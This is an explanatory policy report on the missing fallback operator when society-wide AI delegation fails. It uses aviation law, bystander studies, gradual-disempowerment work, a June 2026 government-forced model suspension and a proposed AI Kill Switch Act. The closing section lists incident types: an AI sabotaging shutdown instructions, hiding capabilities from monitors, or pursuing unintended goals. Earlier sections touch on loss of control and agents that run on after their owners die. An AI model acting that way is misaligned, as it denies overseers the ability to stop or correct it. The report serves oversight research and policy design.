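# Who takes over when AI fails? The missing fallback operator in society-wide AI delegation

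## The pilot in command and what AI delegation lacks

A fallback operator is the person or body that must take control of an automated system, or bring it to a safe state, when the automation fails or people can no longer trust it. In aviation, this role belongs to the pilot in command, who is directly responsible for the aircraft's operation and has final authority over it. Every flight has a pilot in command, whose duties begin before takeoff.

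Firms, public bodies and individuals now hand AI systems many kinds of work and decisions that people used to handle, such as writing software, answering customers, sorting applications and checking payments for fraud. Each decides for itself, usually about one task at a time. Society-wide delegation is the sum of these separate choices. Nobody makes the choice for society as a whole, so nobody has had to settle, at that level, who takes over when the systems fail.

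Each of these systems usually involves at least two organisations. The developer builds the AI model, and the deployer uses it in its own work or services. If a hospital runs its appointment desk on a laboratory's model, the hospital is the deployer and the laboratory, which may know nothing about appointments, is the developer. Some of the work goes to AI agents, which use tools such as a browser or a payment account to carry out a task in several steps, instead of giving a person an answer to use.

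A system of this kind can go offline, or it can keep running and produce wrong results that look right. In the most serious case, loss of control, the system acts outside its operators' intentions and they cannot readily correct or stop it. All of these failures call for someone to step in, and aviation law helps show what that involves.

### The role in law

In the United States, section 91.3 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, reproduced in eCFR's *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the operation of the aircraft and the final authority over it. In an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may deviate from any of the general operating rules as far as needed to meet the emergency, without seeking permission first. A pilot who does so must send the regulator a written report afterwards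 if the regulator asks for one.

Under *Emergency Procedures* (2015), part of a Federal Aviation Administration manual, a pilot who uses this power to depart from an air traffic control clearance must tell the controllers as soon as possible and obtain an amended one. The manual also sets a very low threshold for asking for help. An aircraft is in at least an urgency condition from the moment its pilot becomes doubtful about position, fuel, weather or anything else that could affect safety, even if there is no damage yet.

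The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, sets the international rules. Its *Annex 2* (2024) gives the pilot in command final authority over the aircraft while in command, and makes the pilot responsible for operating it within the rules "whether manipulating the controls or not". The pilot may depart from the rules only when safety makes it absolutely necessary. The European Union's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 923/2012* (2012) repeats the sentence on final authority word for word.

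Two further provisions of the annex are relevant to automation. Before a flight, the pilot in command must become familiar with all available information relevant to it. For any flight away from the vicinity of an airfield, and for every flight under instrument rules, this includes weather reports, fuel requirements and an alternative course of action in case the flight cannot go as planned. The pilot is therefore legally required to have a fallback plan before the flight begins. The annex also covers the onboard equipment that warns of a possible collision and advises a manoeuvre. Nothing in the rules relieves the pilot of the responsibility to take whatever action will best avert a collision, including manoeuvres based on the equipment's advice.

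### Flight 1549

On January 15, 2009, US Airways flight 1549, an Airbus A320 with 155 people on board, struck a flock of geese about two minutes after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York and lost almost all thrust in both engines. It was less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the cockpit recordings to reconstruct what followed, almost second by second, in its *Aircraft Accident Report*.

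The first officer was flying, and the captain was monitoring. About 12 seconds after the strike, the captain said "my aircraft" and took the controls. Five seconds later he called for the dual-engine failure checklist. The first officer then worked through it while the captain flew, spoke to air traffic control and looked for somewhere to land.

The controller offered runway 13 at LaGuardia, and the captain answered that they were unable to reach it and might end up in the Hudson River. The controller proposed runway 31, and the captain again said "unable". When the controller said runway 4 was available, the captain doubted they could make any runway and asked about Teterboro, an airport in New Jersey. The controller gave him a heading and a runway there. By then, a little over two minutes after the strike, the captain had ruled out Teterboro too, and he told the controller they were going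 into the river. The controller lost radar contact soon afterwards but kept calling, and mentioned Newark airport, seven miles away. The recording stops about three and a half minutes after the strike. Everyone on board survived, five with serious injuries.

Nobody in that exchange argued about who should decide. The controller issued headings and proposed runways, and the captain accepted or refused each proposal. In the last half minute, the captain asked the first officer for ideas, and the first officer said he had none.

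The investigators used a simulator to test whether the crew could have returned to an airport instead. Pilots who had been briefed in advance turned back immediately after the loss of thrust, and eight of 15 usable runs ended in a successful landing. The investigators then tried one run with a 35-second delay, to allow for the time a real crew needs to understand the situation and decide what to do. That landing failed, though a single run is weak evidence. The NTSB also noted that a direct return would have taken the aircraft over Manhattan, and it concluded that ditching offered the best chance of survival. The simulations suggest that the aircraft could have reached an airport about half the time with an immediate turn, but probably not with a turn half a minute later. Any uncertainty in the cockpit over who was in charge would have used up some of that time.

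Birds disabled the engines of Flight 1549, but the automation kept working and helped the crew. The captain started the auxiliary power unit, a small onboard generator, which kept the flight computers in their normal mode, in which they protect the aircraft against a stall. The accident is therefore evidence about how control passes between people in an emergency, but it offers much less evidence about how a person recovers control from a machine that has gone wrong.

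### Shared responsibility with one final authority

The captain shared responsibility for the flight with the airline and a dispatcher, an employee on the ground who plans flights and follows their progress. This division comes from rules for American airlines that are more specific than section 91.3. eCFR's *Responsibility for dispatch release* requires both the pilot in command and the dispatcher to sign the release before departure. They may sign only if both believe that the flight is safe, so either can keep the aircraft on the ground.

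Once a flight is under way, the pilot is in command of the aircraft and crew (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014). An FAA (2010) legal interpretation explains the dispatcher's remaining role. A dispatcher who learns of an emergency must notify the pilot, find out what the pilot has decided and record it. The dispatcher may not declare an emergency against the pilot's judgement, and may act alone only when the pilot cannot be reached.

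Airlines, like AI systems, have several responsible parties, but they also have rules for what happens when those parties disagree or when one is absent. The number of parties involved in an AI system is therefore not in itself the defect.

### Five conditions

This report divides the fallback role into five conditions, which later sections use to examine AI. The division is the report's own and has no legal standing.

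| Condition | What it takes | Its form in aviation |
|---|---|---|
| Naming | Everyone concerned knows, before anything fails, which person or body takes over | One pilot in command for each flight, at the controls or not |
| Authority | The holder may take control, overrule others and set ordinary rules aside | Final authority over the aircraft, with power to deviate in an emergency |
| Awareness | The holder knows the state of the system early enough to act | Study of weather, fuel and alternatives before departure; instruments, crew and controllers in flight |
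| Duty | The holder answers in law for taking over and for failing to | Direct responsibility, with a written report on request |
| Means | The holder has the skill, tools and time to take over, and a safe state to aim for | Flight controls, training, somewhere to land |

A person or body can meet some of these conditions without the others. A regulator with stop power, the legal authority to order a company to restrict, suspend or shut down an AI system, meets much of the authority condition. But it may have no staff who could run the service the next morning. A deployer's engineers may see a fault within minutes but have no mandate to act on it.

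The conditions can also be met in part, as even the captain of flight 1549 met the awareness condition. He believed that he was holding the best gliding speed, but the flight data show that the aircraft was slower than that for most of the descent. The low-speed warning did not sound because the ground-proximity warnings had priority. Neither pilot could tell that the engines could not be restarted, since no instrument showed the extent of the damage, and the first officer spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to relight them. The NTSB attributed part of the difficulty with airspeed to workload and stress. It would therefore be unreasonable to expect perfect awareness from AI when aviation does not achieve it.

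The safe state, in the last row, is where AI may differ most from vehicles. Driving automation engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the stable, stopped state a vehicle enters when it cannot continue its trip. A car can usually pull over, but an aircraft cannot stop in the air, so its pilot needs a runway or, in an emergency, somewhere else to land, such as a river. It is unclear whether AI used in an office or a hospital has any such state. Switching off a tool that drafts advertisements does little harm, but switching off one that assigns ambulances leaves nobody to send them to emergencies.

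### Responsibility, authority and ability

The conditions also have to fit one another. Flemisch, Heesen and colleagues (2012), in *Towards a dynamic balance between humans and automation*, studied how people and machines can share control, and proposed a rule for the fit. As *Meaningful human control* (2021) restates it, an agent's responsibility should not exceed its authority, and its authority should not exceed its ability. In compact form:

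responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

The three quantities have no common unit, so the line can be used to check a design but not to compute anything. It helps identify two mistakes. If responsibility exceeds authority, someone answers for an outcome that they had no right to prevent. If authority exceeds ability, the person with the final word cannot use it. *Meaningful human control* states that giving humans final authority by design does not empower them to act on their responsibility unless they also have the ability. The paper treats responsibility as something that only humans can bear, and would trace it to the relevant engineers, designers, operators, users and managers. That list is manageable for one vehicle but very long for a model with thousands of deployers.

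Of the five conditions, duty corresponds to responsibility in the rule, and awareness and means both fall under ability. Naming has no counterpart. The rule compares the attributes of an agent the designer has already identified, such as a driver or a pilot, so it does not help when the first difficulty is finding that person.

Ability is also harder to keep up than authority, for a reason the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the tasks they understand well enough to specify and leave the rest to a human operator. The operator then watches a system that mostly works, gets little practice, and must take over in the rare cases the designers could not handle. Automation thus removes the easy part of the job, and with it the routine from which people learned the hard part. Flight 1549 supports Bainbridge's point about hard cases more than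 the one about lost practice. US Airways trained its pilots for a double engine failure at 25,000 feet, in exercises that always ended with at least one engine running again. The manufacturer had written the checklist for failures above 20,000 feet and had never considered one for low altitude, and the crew got through about a third of it. None of the other A320 operators that investigators consulted trained for the low-altitude case either. The gap came from judgements about which failures were likely, and the report does not attribute it to any fading of the pilots' skill. The captain had nearly 20,000 flying hours to draw on, while a person who has supervised an AI system for two years and never done the underlying work has no comparable experience.

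### From one agent to an economy

Researchers have begun to work out how an AI agent should hand over to a person. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) draws on older research on shared autonomy, which supplies explicit rules for passing control between a machine and a human. These rules weigh the quality of each one's decisions against the delay and effort of coordinating. Applied to modern agents, they could govern when the agent acts, asks for information, seeks authorization or returns control. They would have to account for permissions, whether an action is reversible, whether a human is available, and uncertainty about what a tool will do. The paper also proposes that the software coordinating an agent track responsibilities and outstanding commitments, so that a failure triggers coordination rather than just another call to the model.

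These are proposals, and they concern an agent and the people working with it. Even at that scale, the availability of a human is an uncertain input to the calculation. In an airliner, a human is almost always available because the pilot in command is on board and has no other job. If an agent returns control by sending a message that nobody reads, it has followed its rule correctly, but no one has taken over.

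At the scale of a society, the worry is more about the cumulative effect of many missed handovers than about any single one. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) consider how extensive delegation and institutional dependence could gradually reduce meaningful human agency without an acute disaster. Their analysis is conceptual, and they assign this path no probability. They also note that people may delegate a great deal and still keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. On this view, the danger depends on whether someone could still take the work back, and the amount of work AI does is a poor measure of it.

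A pilot in command meets all five conditions for a flight. The claim to be tested is that no single person or body does so for AI across an economy, although different people or bodies may well meet some of them.

The pilot-in-command model may not carry over to an economy, because an aircraft is one machine and an economy is not. Aviation has no pilot in command of the whole sky, although system-level controllers such as a national airspace manager do direct traffic. Under ICAO's rules, aircraft in formation operate as a single aircraft for navigation and position reporting, but the flight leader and the pilots in command of the other aircraft are responsible for keeping them apart. Each aircraft keeps its own commander even when flying a few dozen metres from the next. By analogy, AI might need many local fallback operators, one for each deployment that matters, with no single operator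 above them.

How far the doubt extends depends on whether AI systems fail separately. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that failures may become correlated if essential institutions depend on shared models, infrastructure or decision pipelines. When one hospital's scheduling system fails, it can call in temporary staff or switch to another supplier. But if the same model fails in every hospital in the region at once, they will all be trying to hire the same temporary staff that their fallback plans counted on.

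## Why nobody steps in when nobody is named

Two things can go wrong when all the hospitals in a region share one model. When the model fails, each organisation may wait for another to take charge. Nobody may have decided beforehand how many hospitals could safely depend on it, either. One willing and able party can sometimes end an emergency, but no single hospital can change how much the whole region has delegated. Psychologists and game theorists have studied inaction in emergencies closely, but there is much less evidence about the total amount of delegation.

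### Bystanders in an emergency

Diffusion of responsibility means that each party is less ready to act, or less answerable, when several parties could act. Darley and Latané produced this effect in a laboratory in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). They told students at New York University, each alone in a small room, that they would discuss the problems of college life over an intercom. One voice mentioned early on that he was prone to seizures. On his next turn he became incoherent, begged for help and choked, and after about two minutes his microphone cut out. All the voices except the student's were recordings. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the student could not talk to the other listeners or find out what they were doing.

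The experimenters varied how many other people each student believed were listening. Of the students who thought they alone could hear the seizure, 85% went to report it before the microphone cut out. That share fell to 62% among students who thought one other person was listening, and to 31% among those who thought four others were. The average time to respond rose from 52 seconds to 93 and then to 166. The groups were small, with 13, 26 and 13 students, but differences this large would rarely arise by chance.

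The students who stayed in their rooms were concerned. Many had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought these students were still torn over whether to help when the experiment ended after six minutes. Personality tests did not predict who would help, and the students believed the presence of others had not affected them.

A bystander in such a situation could hold back because the pressure to act falls on nobody in particular, because any blame will be shared, or because somebody else may already have acted out of sight. For example, a hospital that notices odd results from an AI model may assume that the developer has heard the same complaint from a hundred other customers and is already working on it.

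The percentages describe individual students, but the victim needs only one person to help. If each of n listeners helps with probability P, independently of the others, the chance that at least one helps is 1 − (1 − P)^n. Applied to the three percentages, the formula gives 85% for one listener, 86% for two and 84% for five. So by the time the microphone cut out, extra listeners had made almost no difference to the victim's chance of getting help, but they had delayed it. Darley and Latané calculated that 45 seconds into the seizure, a lone listener had about a 50% chance of having gone for help, and a group of five had none. The simulator runs for flight 1549 suggest how much a delay of that length can matter.

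### The volunteer's dilemma

Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, modeled this kind of situation as a game. N parties choose whether to act, all at the same time and without talking to each other. If at least one acts, every party receives a benefit b, and each party that acts incurs a cost c, which is smaller than b. A party does best to stand back if someone else will act and to act if nobody else will.

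Guha (2020), in *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma*, sets out the standard solution for identical parties, each of which acts with the same probability v. A party that acts receives b − c for certain. A party that stands back receives b only if at least one of the other N − 1 acts. If the parties are willing to leave the choice to chance, the two options must be worth the same:

b − c = b × (1 − (1 − v)^(N−1))

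This simplifies to (1 − v)^(N−1) = c/b, so each party stands back with probability (c/b)^(1/(N−1)). For nobody to act, all N must stand back:

P(nobody acts) = (c/b)^(N/(N−1))

Suppose that acting costs a fifth of what it gains for each party, so c/b = 0.2.

| Number of parties | Chance that a given party acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |
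| 100 | 1.6% | just under 20% |

As the group grows, each party becomes less likely to act. The extra parties do not make up for this, so the chance that nobody acts rises towards 20%. The parties also gain nothing from the chance to free-ride, since each ends up with b − c on average, the same as if it had always acted.

The opposite mistake is also common in the model, where both parties act 64% of the time when there are two. Two calls to the fire brigade do no harm, but if two organisations both take control of an ambulance dispatch system, they could send the same crew to different places.

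Naming one party removes both problems. Besides the solution in which everyone leaves the choice to chance, the game has N others, each with a different party acting while the rest stand back. Without a named party, they have no way to agree on one of these. If everyone knows in advance who is named, that party expects no help and acts, because acting yields b − c and waiting yields nothing. The others know this and stay out. With ten parties, the chance that nobody acts falls from 17% to zero, and only one party acts. In the model, this works without fines or orders.

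Naming a party works only if that party loses less by acting than it gains. A developer might lose more revenue by withdrawing a popular AI system than it would suffer from the harm to its customers' patients. It would then not act, even though everyone had named it, unless a legal duty changed the calculation. The model also assumes that the named party notices the emergency and can end it alone. Naming therefore settles who acts only if the other four conditions of the fallback role are already in place.

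### What groups do in practice

The percentages in the table poorly predict how real groups behave. *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) found in a laboratory game that individuals volunteered less in larger groups, as the theory predicts. But larger groups were less likely to have no volunteer at all, the opposite of the prediction. *Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2019) tested groups of three to about 100 people and found that even individual volunteering did not fall steadily with group size.

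The intercom experiment also suggests that someone in a large group will usually help, given enough time. By the end, 62% of the students who believed that four others were listening had reported the seizure. At that rate, the chance that five such listeners would all fail to report it is below 1%. Guha suggests that some people always plan for the worst case, in which nobody else helps, and that a large enough group will contain at least one of them. Goeree and colleagues can explain their own results by adding random variation to people's choices, which also makes it likely that someone in a large group will help.

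In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied bystanders outside the laboratory by coding security camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of them. On average, just under four of about 16 bystanders stepped in. Victims therefore usually got help even though most people present did nothing. Each extra bystander multiplied the odds of an intervention by about 1.1. The study did not test whether each person was less willing to help in company than alone, so it does not contradict Darley and Latané on that point. It also counted mild acts, such as a calming gesture, as interventions, and the cameras covered nightlife and business districts, where drink may have made some people bolder.

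This is good evidence against the belief that crowds look on and do nothing, but much weaker evidence about organisations. People in the street could see the fight and whether anyone else had stepped in, and they did not have to ask a manager or a lawyer first. Organisations that share a faulty AI model are more like the students on the intercom, since each sees its own errors and may not know how the others are responding. Holding back an aggressor also takes only a few seconds, while replacing an AI system that assigns ambulances requires trained dispatchers for as long as the fault lasts.

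Evidence from paid work is more relevant here. *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size* (Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter, 2025) reports an experiment with more than 2,000 people hired through an online labour market to rate user comments for hate speech. The experimenters then asked for one volunteer per team to rate another batch. If anyone agreed, every team member received a €0.90 bonus. Between 51% and 55% of workers volunteered, whether the team had 3, 30 or 300 members. Workers who expected a colleague to volunteer were more willing to do so themselves, the opposite of what the model predicts. Team size did matter among another set of workers, who were told that the extra task had no purpose beyond the money.

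People may therefore volunteer for work they think worthwhile, even in a large team. But at those rates, a team of three would have no volunteers about one time in ten, and a team of 300 would have more than 150 people doing a job that needed one. Surplus ratings are harmless, but 150 people trying to take over the same service would get in each other's way.

Darley and Latané also distinguished between reporting an emergency and dealing with it directly, which often takes skill or strength. Their students only had to report it, and every student who left the room went to an experimental assistant sitting at the end of the corridor. Someone in a large group may be very likely to raise the alarm, but this helps little if nobody has the job of responding.

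### A single decider, or an elected one

Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, asked whether any procedure for joint decisions can avoid diffusion of responsibility. They call a party responsible for an outcome if, at some point beforehand, it had a strategy that would have prevented that outcome whatever the others did. Responsibility is diffuse if the procedure can end with two or more responsible parties. A dictator is a party that can secure any possible outcome, whatever the others do.

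They proved that every procedure without diffusion is an "elected dictatorship", meaning it always reaches a point where one party can choose freely among all the outcomes. Which party this is may depend on the earlier steps. With only two parties, one of them must be the dictator from the start.

Whoever makes the last real choice is responsible for the result, because they could have chosen otherwise. If another party could have steered the process away from that result earlier, it would be responsible too. For only the last party to be responsible, the earlier parties must leave every outcome open, which means the last party chooses among all of them.

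Diffuse responsibility can be useful. An airline's pilot and dispatcher both sign the release for a flight, so either could have stopped it from leaving, and responsibility is diffuse by this definition. Aviation accepts this on the ground because a second veto catches mistakes and, at worst, keeps the aircraft at the gate. In the air, where doing nothing is dangerous, the pilot decides alone. A similar split might suit AI, with several parties able to block a risky deployment and one party in charge once it has failed.

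However, a final decider does not always prevent diffusion of responsibility. In a simplified model of American lawmaking, Congress can reject any bill and pass any bill over the president's veto, so it is formally a dictator. But if the president vetoes a bill and Congress fails to override the veto, both are responsible for the bill's failure, because the president could have signed it and Congress could have overridden the veto.

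The theorem applies only when the parties act one after another and each knows what the earlier ones did. Naumov and Tao point out that a majority vote by paper ballot avoids diffusion without a dictator. But with three or more voters, no single voter can guarantee a different result, so by their definition nobody is responsible for it. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) contains a parallel result about outcomes with no responsible party. When everyone has full information and the decision is yes or no, only an elected dictatorship always leaves somebody responsible. This no longer holds if there is a third option, and when AI fails there often is one, such as keeping the system running with fewer permissions.

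Developers, deployers and regulators act at the same time, and each has only part of the information, so neither theorem describes them directly. The definition in Naumov and Tao also covers only the power to prevent an outcome, so a party that could have stopped a system counts as fully responsible even if it had no reason to suspect a fault. The results are more useful as a guide to design. They suggest agreeing beforehand on a procedure that leads to one decider in each case. The decider can differ from case to case, so there can still be many local fallback operators.

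### Many hands and the total

Even if every AI system had a fallback operator, it wouldn't follow that anyone had decided how much work society as a whole should hand over to AI. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described an older form of this difficulty among public officials, which he called the problem of many hands. So many people contribute to what a government does that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible for the result. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum extended the argument to computer systems, which are also made by many people and often by several organisations.

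AI agents can make the problem worse. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent built on open-source code from contributors around the world, and another that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner has died. If either causes harm, there may be no person or company to turn to. The paper proposes making such agents "addressable", which means giving each one a stable identity so that others can find it and hold it to its obligations. The precedent is maritime law, under which a court that can't reach a ship's owner can seize the ship and sell it to pay for the damage it caused. Addressability would name the agent as the party that answers for harm, but someone else would still have to take over its work.

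Delegation can also cause trouble when every system works as intended. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes gradual loss of control as unintentional, and as something that no single agent brings about through a single event. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how this might happen. It argues that economies and states serve human interests fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they need human work to function. As AI replaces that work, institutions have less incentive to serve people, even if no AI system ever seeks power.

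In their account of the economy, four incentives drive the change. Firms that keep strict human oversight fall behind competitors that cede more control. AI systems can be copied, while a human expert takes years to train. Employing people brings taxes and labour rules that have few equivalents for AI. Once people expect AI to take over a task, firms and individuals stop investing in the skills it requires. The decline in training affects the fallback role most directly, because it removes the people who could take the work back.

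One organisation cannot reverse this alone. Suppose that 20 hospitals run their appointments on the same model, that each would need five schedulers if it failed, and that the local agencies have 30 in total. Each hospital's plan to hire from the agencies is sensible on its own, but if the model fails everywhere, six hospitals get staff and 14 do not. A cautious hospital could employ five schedulers of its own, paying them even in years when nothing went wrong. That would protect it in a failure, but would only reduce the number of hospitals without staff from 14 to 13.

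This differs from the volunteer's dilemma, in which one volunteer is enough for everyone. Naming one of the 20 hospitals as the fallback operator would not help the others unless it also got authority over their staffing or the money to hire for all of them. Someone must be able to set a limit or a minimum reserve for the whole region.

### Whether markets and laws correct the drift

Many large changes have gone well enough without anyone overseeing the whole. For example, nobody decided how much farm or factory work machines should do in total. Kulveit and colleagues themselves note that labour's share of American GDP has stayed at around 60% for more than a century. Firms that automate badly lose customers, and legislatures pass laws when voters object. *Let George Do It* points out, in a discussion of the volunteer's dilemma, that large groups that have overcome the temptation to free-ride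 are not hard to find.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the sociological version of this case. He argues that gradual catastrophe scenarios include only the feedback that makes matters worse, and leave out the resistance, conflict and organised action that would slow the process down. He says people have not responded to new technology so passively in the past. The criticism is fair about emphasis but goes a little too far, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate to stop the process. They answer that people might not, since companies that profit from AI would use their growing wealth to influence both policy and public opinion.

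The long stability of labour's share of income is evidence for the objection. *Gradual Disempowerment* replies that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people free to move to more complex ones, while AI may compete with people in nearly all cognitive work, including the jobs they would move to. This is a prediction about what AI will be able to do, so a century of data on other machines cannot settle whether it is correct.

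Markets correct an error when whoever made it suffers the consequences soon enough to notice. A hospital whose AI books patients into the wrong clinics will hear about it within days and can change supplier. But in an ordinary year, a hospital without spare schedulers runs just as well for less money, which gives it a competitive advantage. Patients cannot know that the spare schedulers are gone until the day all 20 hospitals need them. Market pressure is therefore likely to remove unreliable AI, but it may increase dependence on AI that almost always works.

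Laws can do better, since a legislature could require every hospital to keep a minimum number of trained staff. But the legislature would then be deciding the total. Anyone who relies on law therefore accepts that someone must be responsible for the total, and claims that someone already is. That may well be right in a sector whose regulator monitors how much firms delegate and has the power to limit it. Still, legislation is slow, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to spread faster than regulators can adapt.

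Public resistance may not be orderly either. Jedlička himself thinks AI's path could branch, reverse or change abruptly, and that the mere expectation of very advanced AI could cause serious social conflict. He gives the example of a bank run, in which customers wrongly believe a bank is about to fail, withdraw their money and so make it fail. Users could lose faith in a widely used model just as quickly, with or without good reason. The drift towards delegation would then stop without anyone in charge, but all 20 hospitals would phone the agencies on the same morning.

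## Who has legal power to order an AI system stopped

Stop power is a public official's legal power to make a company stop an AI system it wants to keep running. Users can stop using a model, and a company can withdraw its own, without anyone's permission. In June 2026, the US government used an export law as an improvised stop power. The European Commission has a stop power that legislators designed for AI models, and members of the US Congress and the British Parliament have proposed others.

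### The June shutdown

On June 12, 2026, the American company Anthropic switched off two of its newest AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for every customer in the world. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a directive at 5:21 p.m. Washington time that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model, inside or outside the United States. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it cut off everyone. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane, puts the deadline at roughly 90 minutes. If Anthropic used all of that time, a British hospital that ran its bookings on Fable 5 would have lost access to the model shortly before midnight on a Friday.

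The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, also cite this government action in support of their bill. They write in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) that the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut the models down. *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (Digital Policy Alert, 2026) lists a single measure, in force from June 12 until the department ended it on June 30, which accounts for the 18 days that Fable 5 was offline. Anthropic had restored the model worldwide by July 1, Bove (2026) reported in Fortune.

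The government restricted foreign access to the models but did not order a shutdown. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of export. The department regularly sends such letters to American companies that sell computer chips to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed this one, which required a licence before Anthropic gave any foreign person either model, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Using a model over the internet counted as an export. The letter also threatened Anthropic with criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.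 Anthropic decided that it could comply only by switching the models off for everyone.

The legal basis was new and contested. Lutnick relied partly on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorizes interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also relied on a regulation that lets the department require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that he named this risk in the letter. An essay in the Harvard Law Review calls the choice of that regulation odd because it covers a defined set of foreign users, while the letter covered all foreign users.

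Mayer Brown's lawyers raise two further doubts. The department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, as distinct from its source code or its weights (the numbers a model learns in training). It had also said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. A bill pending in Congress would extend the export rules to remote access, which suggests that its sponsors think the department does not yet have that power.

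Lutnick did not have to consult other departments first. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026). Ordinary licence applications also go to the departments of State, Defense and Energy. Members of Congress asked in a June 18 letter whether the department had bypassed the interagency and public notice process in the 2018 act (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). A customer with employees in Canada sued to have the directive set aside. Lutnick withdrew the directive within three weeks of issuing it, so the court may have little left to decide.

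The models came back in stages. On June 26 Lutnick exempted a list of "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and Anthropic announced that the government had approved its use by organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure in the United States. By then these organisations had been without it for two weeks. The loss also stunted the cyber capabilities of American allies, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Other customers could switch to Anthropic's older models, which stayed online throughout, or to a competitor's. How well that worked would have depended on what each customer had built around the missing model. Lutnick did not need to consider whether customers had a substitute before he signed, because an export licence requirement does not depend on that.

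### What the government can do without a new law

The export bureau could act the same way again. Kessler told the committee that AI companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". In September President Trump said that existing authorities provide adequate tools to regulate technology companies, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

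However, Americans lost access to the models under the June letter only because Anthropic could not tell which users were American. A company that checks its users' nationality could comply with a similar letter by cutting off only foreigners, and the model would keep running in the United States even if the danger was there. Export rules also do little about open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, because the rules generally exempt technology that is already public.

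Other emergency laws fit less well. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block transactions that involve a foreign interest, but only after declaring an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. The Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to put government orders ahead of other work. It is mainly a power to get things made, and using it to switch something off would require a strained reading of the law.

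The president's executive order of June 2 doesn't give anyone the power to stop an AI system either. It directs agencies to set up a voluntary arrangement under which developers can show the government a model up to 30 days before release. Kessler was answering a congressman who doubted that the government could compel the next company to take part when he made his remark about tools. The government can thus use the export letter to threaten companies into joining a voluntary scheme, which is different from using it to stop a system that has failed.

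### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act as H.R. 9917 on July 23, 2026. It would give the Secretary of Homeland Security explicit power to order a shutdown. The description below is based on the July 13 draft that Lieu's office published (US House of Representatives, *AI Kill Switch Act*, 2026).

The bill applies to an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It covers a company that operates such a system, or a product that incorporates one, and offers it to others through an online service or something similar. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. The bill could therefore cover large deployers as well as developers.

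The revenue test may not cover a company for a newly released model. Fable 5 came out in June 2026 and earned nothing in 2025. If "such technology" in the definition means the particular model, Anthropic would not have been covered for Fable 5 that summer, however much it earned from older models. If it means all the company's qualifying systems together, revenue from the older models would count. The Secretary would have to update these definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, and could settle the question then.

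Under further rules due in the same 90 days, each covered company would have to keep the technical ability to do four things:

- stop the model from producing output;
- end users' access to it;
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that the company or the Secretary identifies as a risk;
- shut the system down.

The company would also have to report a covered incident to the Secretary within 15 days of becoming aware of it. A Secretary who depended on the report could therefore learn of an emergency two weeks after the company did.

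An emergency order becomes possible once the Secretary determines that a covered incident has occurred. The Secretary acts through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The bill recognizes four kinds of incident. In the first, a system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down. In the second, behavior that the system's developer or operator did not intend causes at least ten deaths or $100 million of economic damage. In the third, the system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. In the fourth, a "loss-of-control scenario", the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

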